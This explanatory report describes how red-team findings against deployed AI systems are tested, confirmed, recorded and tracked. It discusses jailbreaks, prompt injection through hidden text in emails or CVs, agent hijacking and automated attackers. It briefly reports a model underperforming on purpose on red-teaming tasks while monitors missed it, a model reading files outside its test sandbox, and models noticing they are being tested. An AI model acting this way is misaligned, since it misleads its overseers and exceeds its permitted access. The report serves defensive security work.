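# How red-team findings in deployed AI systems are tracked, ranked and fixed

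## What an unmitigated vulnerability in an AI system is

Red-teaming is attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. AI companies red-team their models before and after release, as do government institutes, customers and independent researchers. When testers get an AI system to do something its developer means to prevent, they have found a vulnerability. It stays unmitigated until someone changes the system and shows that the change works. For some kinds of vulnerability, nobody yet knows what change would work.

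*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent teams attack classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. AI developers adopted the practice late. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

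AI red teams have adopted the attack methods of conventional security faster than its procedures for dealing with the results. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional security red teams. All of the AI papers and none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. However, no AI paper reported the planning that security teams do before an engagement, or a stage of vulnerability analysis. Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do internally, but the gap is consistent with another criticism in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, that AI red teams often work without agreed rules for reporting and disclosure.

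### The basic terms

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor that should offer hints but never full solutions. Teachers who pose as lazy pupils to test it are red-teaming it. If the tutor gives the full solution whenever a pupil asks for it as a rhyming poem, that weakness is a vulnerability. The teachers' report of it, with the transcripts and the version of the tutor they used, is a finding. The request for a poem is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks are narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes them from universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests and worry developers most.

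A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour. The tutor's developer might train the model to decline requests for answers. It might also add a classifier, a separate automated system that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Here, it would block any message that contains a complete solution. Developers now combine several layers of safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. A mitigation is a narrower term for a change that someone makes in response to a particular finding.

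In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden text in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. The victim is the recruiter who is using the model, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

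A red-team finding begins when a tester attacks the system and reports what failed. Someone else reproduces the failure to confirm it, then ranks its severity, meaning how much harm it could do given who could use it and how easily. The developer builds a mitigation, and a tester repeats the attack to see whether the mitigation holds. Some risk usually remains, and someone with the authority to decide has to accept that risk or else restrict or withdraw the system. The company then tells those who need to know, such as deployers, other developers or a regulator. Majumdar and colleagues call for much the same process and add that the verifier should check whether the fix has introduced new problems. Without this process, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They do not expect organisations to fix everything that a red team finds.

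### Undiscovered, open, and wrongly closed

People use "unmitigated" for three situations that call for quite different responses.

Every deployed model probably has vulnerabilities that nobody has found. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a clean test result gives only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause, because attack techniques keep changing. A developer cannot rank or schedule fixes for vulnerabilities it has not found, but it can be held responsible for how thoroughly it looked.

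Other vulnerabilities are known and open, meaning someone has confirmed the finding but no mitigation has yet been shown to work. A case from May 2026 comes close to this. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It refused every harmful request the testers made plainly. They then tried a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it succeeded every time, without modification and with about 15 minutes of effort. The vulnerability was public and unfixed, but the test could not establish whether anyone at DeepSeek had seen the jailbreak, confirmed the problem and released the new model anyway.

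The third situation, a vulnerability that is recorded as fixed but still works, is in some ways the worst, because people have stopped watching it. It can arise when the retest repeats only the original wording of an attack. An attacker can rephrase without limit, which is why David C warns against blocking known phrases. It can also arise when the attackers improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports two rounds of automated prompt injection against the model in the same 40 coding scenarios, with the company's injection detectors switched on. The older attack tool succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 12.80%. Anthropic considers the stronger tool's advantages unrealistic, because it trains on the same scenarios it attacks and gets 200 tries at each. Even so, a team that had closed its findings because of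 the 2% figure would have had to reopen some of them.

### Who knows, and when the company knows

Knowledge of a vulnerability starts with the tester who finds it and spreads unevenly. An engineer who sorts incoming reports may learn of it next, then the team that owns the product, the safety staff, the lawyers and perhaps the executive who approves releases. The tester is often an outsider. Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, a testing partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its closed test environment, behavior that none of Anthropic's own evaluations caught. The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

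To establish when it knew about a vulnerability, a company should record both when a report detailed enough to reproduce the failure reached someone whose job was to receive it, and when its own staff reproduced the failure. The finding is open from the second date, but the company is accountable for the time between the two. If only the second date counted, a company could avoid knowing about any vulnerability by never opening its reports. The finding isn't treated as open on receipt because some reports are mistaken or exaggerated. Particular laws set their own tests for when a company knows. Anthropic has said it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should shorten the time between receipt and confirmation. Public posts are harder to catch because nobody sends them to the developer, and a company that doesn't look for them can remain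 unaware of a vulnerability for a long time.

### Why the software routine fits badly

Software companies have an established process for handling vulnerabilities, in which someone reports a flaw and the vendor patches it and closes the report. Coordinated disclosure grew up around this process. The finder tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed time for a fix. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, describes three decades of this practice, including a shared system of identifiers for individual flaws (CVEs) and a requirement that US civilian agencies have a disclosure policy.

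The routine works because a software fault usually has a specific location. In SQL injection, an attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. David C explains that the fix is the parameterised query, a way of writing the request so that the database engine can never treat the input as an instruction. A language model has no place for such a barrier, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and warns buyers about products that claim to stop it.

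The developer has no line of code to correct, so they retrain the model or build safeguards around it. OpenAI has given this as a reason for excluding model security issues from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. It said such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The statement appears in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of vendors' disclosure policies, which also found that 82% of vendors had no policy specific to AI.

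Behaviour also varies between attempts, so a single failed attack gives a tester little evidence for closing a finding. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% within ten attempts. The lower figure after 200 suggests that some scenarios were easy to exploit while others resisted every attempt. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

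Fixes also have side effects. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. In tests of Fable 5.1, a safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have left the product more exposed to another. When a classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests is triggered, the product sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round of coding attacks, with the injection detectors off, the older model answered 95% of the requests, and attacks on those succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is rough because the classifier sorted the requests, so the two groups may differ in other ways. On a separate outside benchmark, Anthropic found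 almost no difference between the models.

The same attack may work on several developers' models. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Software flaws can also affect many vendors, and *FLARE-AI* points to an existing protocol for coordinating among them. But someone must first work out whose models are affected.

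The deployer, which puts the model to use, may be a different organisation from the developer that built it. A recruiter who rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it, but can wait for a fix, change supplier or limit what the model is able to do. David C passes on a simple rule for setting those limits: a model reading text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. Open-weight models also limit the developer, who cannot patch the copies that other people already hold, as Struppek and colleagues note.

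Long-lived problems without a general patch also exist outside AI. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes internet traffic. Engineers block the specific exploits they can, make the rest harder to carry out, and add layers of defense. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, and each specific form of it as a separate vulnerability. The class "prompt injection" can then stay open for years while individual findings under it open and close, which seems more accurate than a single entry that someone marks as fixed.

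### Testing the model and testing the system

A red team can attack the model alone or the whole product, including its instructions, filters, tools and permissions. The results can differ widely. Sinha and colleagues observe that a system can be vulnerable even when each of its parts is safe, and that a system with some unsafe parts can still be secure. If a model that scores CVs follows instructions hidden in one of them, the flaw is a nuisance when a person reads every score, but much worse when the system sends out interview invitations itself.

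In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without the extra safeguards and in none with them, across 110 test environments. The product Anthropic tested does not run without these safeguards, but the 2.64% figure is still a useful indication of how much depends on them.

Bowen and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, make a general case for reporting test results from both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models. A pre-mitigation model has no safety measures and refuses nothing, while a post-mitigation model has had refusal training and filters added. (They use "mitigation" for every safeguard, not only those added in response to a finding.) Tests of the first estimate what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and tests of the second estimate how well the safeguards work. Both results are needed to distinguish two cases. A model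 that has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably may be fit for supervised access over the internet, but its developer should not release the weights. A model that lacks those abilities and refuses poorly may be safe to deploy today, but its safeguards will need strengthening before they are used in a more capable successor.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's short version of the argument, illustrates this with two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. Both scored 70–75% on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests that the researchers built from the test, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to unprotected models and used the knowledge test instead, so the figures illustrate the method and are not an assessment of the products.

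In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published both results. Practice has since changed. In a system card, Anthropic reports that a "helpful-only" variant of its September 2026 model, with reduced safety training, scored high in a test of running online influence campaigns, and that the fully trained version refused the task. The labels are still inconsistent, however. One passage of the same card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, while another describes it as having more permissive ones. In the browser tests, "without safeguards" meant without the injection defences, and the classifiers for cybersecurity and biology were still running. Anyone comparing two such figures first has to establish which safeguards were off.

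## Testing a deployed system for vulnerabilities its safeguards miss

To find the vulnerabilities in a deployed product, testers have to attack it as its users receive it, with every safeguard switched on. For example, a hypothetical mail assistant reads its users' incoming mail, summarises it, drafts replies, and can open and send files from their drives. It handles a million emails a day, and about 10 of them contain a prompt injection. The company that runs the assistant cannot learn how well it resists these attacks by watching ordinary traffic, because a random sample of 1,000 emails has only about a 1% chance of including one, so testers have to write emails containing prompt injections and send them to the assistant.

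### Setting up the test

Testers first write down what the system must not do, in terms they can check. "The assistant must not send a file to anyone its user has not named" is specific enough to test, unlike "The assistant must be secure", because testers can check the outgoing mail. The outgoing mail is also better evidence than the assistant's own account of what it did.

Tests need to report a separate result for each forbidden outcome, because outcomes can differ widely in both how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave an agent (a model that can use tools and act for a user) ordinary office tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious goals,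 but the rate varied widely by goal. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which could let an attacker launch further attacks. It much less often emailed the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleted the originals and sent a ransom demand, though one such success would be a disaster for the user.

Testers next list every route by which outsiders can reach the system. For the mail assistant, these routes include the body of an email, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page the assistant opens from a link. They also include any programming interface that lacks some of the safeguards and any older model that answers some of the requests.

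Testers who try only the chat window can miss the worst problems. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a month-long public competition to attack AI agents, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. When the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

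If outsiders will do the testing, the company also has to decide who they are, what access they get and what guidance they need. These are the main design choices that Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* adds the format of the testers' final reports. Agreeing on the format early helps because someone else will have to reproduce each failure from the report.

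### Known attacks first, then a free search

Testers begin the attack by replaying what has worked before, on this product or on others. Replays take little effort and catch failures like the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best candidates are attacks that once broke well-defended models, because in the Gray Swan competition these tended to break weaker models too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same result for a later contest, and adds that attacks on weak models were not especially likely to transfer to strong ones. Some attacks need little adapting. One template from the Gray Swan competition, with only the harmful task swapped, worked for 58% of the forbidden behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

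The replay set should include reworded attacks, because developers often patch against only the exact text of widely circulated ones. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore adapted most of the public techniques they collected before using them.

Even a good set of known attacks to replay becomes outdated. CAISI tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted published attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments they weren't written for. The model is old now, but this increase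 is still the clearest reason to develop new attacks as well as replay known ones.

After the replays, skilled attackers should get the list of forbidden outcomes, the list of routes, and freedom to try whatever they like. They should record how much effort each success took, because with enough time they nearly always succeed. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though the effort required varied widely. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later.

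Effort also varies between kinds of request on the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives an example in which a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours and one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. He calls time "a pretty rough metric". The time an attack takes depends partly on what the attacker already knows. The 10-minute attack in the trends report used a publicly known vulnerability, while the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak. A useful log therefore records the hours, the number of attempts and the money spent, along with the attacker's prior knowledge and any access that an outsider would lack.

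### Success rates and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. If a tester plants an instruction in an email, sends it to a mail assistant 200 times, and the assistant leaks a file six times, the rate is 3%. With only six successes, the estimate is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 6.4%.

A rate of 3% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If every try has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

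1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%.

At the lower end of the interval the same sum gives about 51%, and at the upper end about 96%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because targets differ, and the formula can err in either direction. Suppose the tester had used 20 mailboxes, ten times each, and all six leaks had come from one mailbox whose owner had given the assistant wider permissions. Fifty tries would almost certainly produce a leak from that mailbox but might produce none from another. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five malicious goals, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%, which suggests a mix of easy and hard targets, as in the Claude Opus 4.6 results.

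Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers with the same number of tries against an OpenAI model. The attacker that revised its attack after each response succeeded more often than the one that made separate attempts. The defender can also lower the odds, for instance by blocking a sender after the first suspicious email. The 78% figure for the mail assistant is therefore a reasonable warning but a poor forecast. It would be better to measure success within 50 tries directly, on many different mailboxes.

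Published success rates also differ in what they measure, sometimes for the same set of attacks. Participants in the Gray Swan competition made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* records at least one success for every forbidden behaviour on every model, so the rate per behaviour was 100%. The rate per attempt is more relevant to a company worried about one hostile email, while the rate per behaviour is more relevant to one that expects a crowd to attack for a month.

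### Choosing the testers

An internal team knows the product and can test every new version, including unreleased changes, but it may share the designers' assumptions about what an attacker would try. Hired experts bring experience from other systems, and they can work quickly if the company lets them see more than a real attacker would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for more than a month before its July release. They could read the automated safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours, roughly 80 years on a single chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

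Government institutes can devote specialised staff to the most dangerous misuse, and they have no product to sell. UK AISI had similar inside access to GPT-5.6, plus the exact wording of the safety policy. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and some kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate those UK AISI reported, and that it mitigated everything the four private teams found. UK AISI still expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Other developers' systems may also have gaps that another skilled team could find, even after a large internal search and testing by several good contractors.

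Public competitions produce more attacks, and more varied ones. The Gray Swan contest offered $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per successful attack. In the later competition that CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against every model. Competitions are good for comparing models and for adding attacks to a replay set, but less suited to checking a particular product. The organisers usually have to simulate the product's tools and data, since a mail assistant holding real mail, for example, could not safely be opened to public attack. Prizes for speed and for the number of successes may also draw people towards easier targets.

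Automated attackers can run far more often than people can. One example is GPT-Red, a model that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and that the company keeps for internal use. It was trained against a group of defender models. In each round, GPT-Red receives a scenario, a goal such as stealing simulated private data, and one place to insert text, such as a single search result. It tries attacks on the defender, observes the results and submits its best one. Automated checks reject any attack that alters something a real outsider could not reach. GPT-Red is rewarded if the attack works, and the defender is rewarded for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Training then updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

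OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of scenarios from an earlier public competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human red-teamers found one in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

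GPT-Red's results on OpenAI's newer model are harder to interpret. Only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections, the kind a user types into the chat, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The test scenarios were new, so the model had learned something general, but the attacker was the same one used in training. The figure doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker with different methods. It also doesn't cover hidden text, which is the mail assistant's main problem. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

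A model used as a red-teamer also may not always try its hardest. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on red-teaming and other safety research tasks, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A company can check for underperformance by planting a known vulnerability in a test copy of its product and seeing whether the automated attacker finds it.

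For the mail assistant, it would make sense to run the replay set and an automated attacker on every release, and to bring in outside experts whenever the assistant gains a new ability, such as sending files.

### Comparing models on the AI Security Leaderboard

Companies' own tests rarely let a deployer compare one model's safeguards with another's. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published on July 29, 2026, is meant to provide a common measure. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested these attacks on four flagship models, using 360 harmful requests across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first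 screened each attack on a small sample of the requests and ran the full set only for attacks that passed. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
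| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak. It states that these costs are not market prices, and someone without the toolkit would first have to build one. For the two models in which testing found no universal jailbreak, the figure is a statistical lower bound, because finding none in 1,000 random draws is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three per 1,000.

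Skill made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. But both kinds of attack did best against much the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini. This suggests that testers of any product could save expert effort by using random search to find the weak areas, then having experts attack those. A new release also needs the whole test again. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological universal jailbreaks that the expert's attacks had exposed in Grok 4.3, but it did about as badly or worse in the other four domains.

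FAR.AI's result of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to contradict UK AISI's earlier finding of universal jailbreaks in the same model. OpenAI published UK AISI's result on July 9, a few days before FAR.AI tested the model, and by then had worked to mitigate the reported jailbreaks. This work can explain only part of the difference, because UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

The main difference is the attackers. Timm and colleagues sent fixed messages, some with scripted follow-ups, and excluded all methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses. UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks and could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels as they worked. They also tested long tasks in which the model used tools, whereas FAR.AI scored only chat replies.

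The two organisations had also reached different results on the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, but UK AISI found one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The results are compatible, since an attacker who combines public techniques at random will probably get nowhere with GPT-5.6 Sol, while a skilled team with inside information can break it in hours. Neither test measured how long the same team would need without that information, which is what a deployer would most like to know.

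### Access, graders and versions

Testers often report few failures because they had little chance to find any. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes outside evaluators who get days with a new model where they once had weeks, and who share a single connection with a usage cap. If the mail assistant's true leak rate is 3%, a tester limited to 20 attempts has a 54% chance of seeing no leak. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". This makes it harder for them to insist on more time. A report of a clean result should therefore include the number of attempts and the time the testers had.

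Models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples from its alignment evaluations, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that the drop could mean the model notices tests less often, or only that its awareness is less visible to evaluators. Test emails for the mail assistant should therefore at least look like ordinary business mail, with plausible senders and some earlier messages in the mailbox.

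Large tests rely on automated graders to decide which attacks succeeded, and the graders make mistakes. FAR.AI used three graders and counted an attack as successful only if all three agreed. When its staff labelled 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. In biology the graders missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly across responses, even a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed that threshold in biology, so the misses are probably concentrated in particular kinds of answer. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence that none exist than the same result in cyber, where Timm and colleagues found that the graders missed 11.4%.

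The mail assistant's testers can check for leaked files more easily than for harmful text, because a file either leaked or did not. When they test for harmful text, they should have people read a sample of the responses that the grader scored as safe, as well as those it flagged.

Finally, the tested version may not be the one in use. On August 6, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). FAR.AI had tested the model in July, so its result does not cover the version that ChatGPT users received three weeks later, although both have the same name. Deployers cause similar mismatches when they change the assistant's instructions, give it another tool or relax a filter after the test. Testers should record all of these settings with the date and repeat their successful attacks on the live product, using a dummy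 mailbox and disposable files.

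## Confirming, recording and tracking findings

After a tester logs a successful attack, someone at the company has to repeat it, look for its cause, write it down in a form that others can use, and assign it to a person with a deadline before anyone is obliged to fix the problem.

### Repeating the attack

The mail assistant leaked a file in six of the tester's 200 attempts, a rate of 3%. An engineer who repeats the attack only ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no leak (0.97^10), and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The engineer needs 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, or 213 if the true rate is 1.4%, the lower end of the tester's confidence interval. Nine leaks in 300 attempts, for example, would confirm the finding and provide a baseline for judging a fix.

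The engineer should try the attack on both the version the tester used and the one now in service. If it works only on the older version, the vulnerability may be gone, or a change may have blocked only this wording of the attack. Reports often leave the version unclear. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers say they need the model, its version, the channel through which the tester reached it and the location, which determines which laws apply. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey asked only for the model's name. The name is not enough for a product like Claude, which comes in several versions and modes and runs inside other companies' software.

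Staff can also dismiss a finding too early because they trust another safeguard to contain it. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI engineers first considered a set of vulnerabilities "useless" to an attacker for this reason. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in 50% of attempts. Engineers who expect another safeguard to stop an attack should test that safeguard before closing the report.

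### How much evidence a finding needs

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes, from the judges' side, a two-day exercise at DEF CON in August 2024 in which hackers and a developer's staff argued over what counts as proof. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers. Participants had to show that the system contradicted its model card, the developer's description of what the model is for and how well it performs. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each problem mattered, whether the data supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* instead gives a total of $7,850, paid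 to 48 people.

Fully reviewing a report took about as much care as reviewing a small scientific paper, so the panel did this only for reports that passed some quick checks. Most reports failed these checks and were sent back, usually because the hacker had shown a single example of a failure that the developer already knew could happen. AI Village, which ran the exercise, had explained beforehand in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that no model is right every time, so one bad answer could be a fluke, and a report needs a representative set of prompts that shows a tendency.

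This frustrated some participants from conventional security, who were used to proving a vulnerability with one working exploit. During the first day, the panel added a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and kept the $500 prize for evidence of a systematic failure. It received so many single jailbreaks that it stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer objected to both the original standard and the change, but kept discussing his reports with the judges. He learned to demonstrate general failures and left with $2,350.

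Feedback improved other reports too. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley describes adding nine prompts, the percentage of incorrect answers, and the model card claim that those answers contradicted. The winner of the prize for best single submission, who wrote CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, had found eight prompts that reliably made OLMo give false legal information, and the judges asked for 20. The finished report showed that the model would give legal advice and describe laws that did not exist.

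The institute responded by adding a warning to the model card that OLMo is no substitute for a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues expected this to prevent harm among responsible users, but users who never read the card would get the same false advice as before. They also expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreaks that participants found. AI Village later announced a third exercise, centred on the evaluations themselves.

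The panel's standard of proof suits claims about averages. If a developer promises in a model card that its model will refuse 95% of toxic questions, one answer to a toxic question does not contradict that claim. But the mail assistant must never send a file to anyone its user has not named, so a single verified leak is enough to open a finding. The company still needs further attempts to measure how often the leak occurs, but it should open the record first.

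A company could also copy DEF CON's practice of logging every prompt and answer, which prevented participants from submitting only their successes, and its spot checks, which exposed several reports whose arguments did not match their data. On the second day, the organisers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. A company with the same rule would miss attacks that work only in other languages, so it needs access to people who can read those languages.

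### Grouping reports that share a cause

Many of the DEF CON jailbreaks reflected a single design choice. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. This left more room for jailbreaks than blocking the request outright. The judges had not expected this setting and discovered it while processing the reports. If each jailbreak had gone to a different engineer, the engineers might have written many small patches without noticing the setting.

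A practical rule is to group reports when the team expects one change to fix them all, and to keep each attack as a separate test under the shared finding. Suppose the mail assistant also leaks files when the hidden instruction arrives in a calendar invitation. If the team plans to make the assistant ask its user before sending any file to a new address, the email and calendar attacks belong to the same finding. If the team instead plans to filter the text of emails, the calendar attack needs its own finding, because the filter wouldn't stop it. The team may therefore have to regroup the reports after it chooses a mitigation.

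Grouping also affects the totals that companies publish. One company might count fifty successful prompts as fifty findings and another might count them as one, so the number of findings is a poor basis for comparing products or red teams.

### The finding record

A record should let someone who was not present repeat the attack, see who is responsible and check what has happened since. The mail assistant's might look like this:

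| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and summary | MA-014: hidden text in an email makes the assistant send a file to an outsider |
| Rule broken | The assistant must not send a file to anyone its user has not named |
| System tested | Release 4.2 on 2 November 2026, with the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filter settings |
| Route and access needed | Body of an email; the attacker needs only the user's address |
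| Where in use | All regions |
| Success rate | Tester: 6 leaks in 200 attempts; company engineer: 9 in 300 |
| Evidence and steps to reproduce | Complete logs in the restricted store |
| Dates | Received 3 November; reproduced 5 November |
| Source and publicity | Hired tester; nothing published |
| Related reports | Two attacks through calendar invitations, probably with the same cause |
| Severity | Awaiting ranking |
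| Owner | The named manager responsible for file sharing |
| Due dates | 6 November for a ranking and a decision on temporary limits; the ranking sets the date for a fix |
| Status | Open; no mitigation tested |

Some of these fields are easy to leave out. In *FLARE-AI*, organisations that receive reports said they need to know whether an attack is already public, or soon will be, to set priorities. Only two of the 12 reporting systems included this question. The record also needs a history of every change, showing who made it and when. Otherwise, somebody could lower the severity or postpone the deadline without leaving a trace for an auditor.

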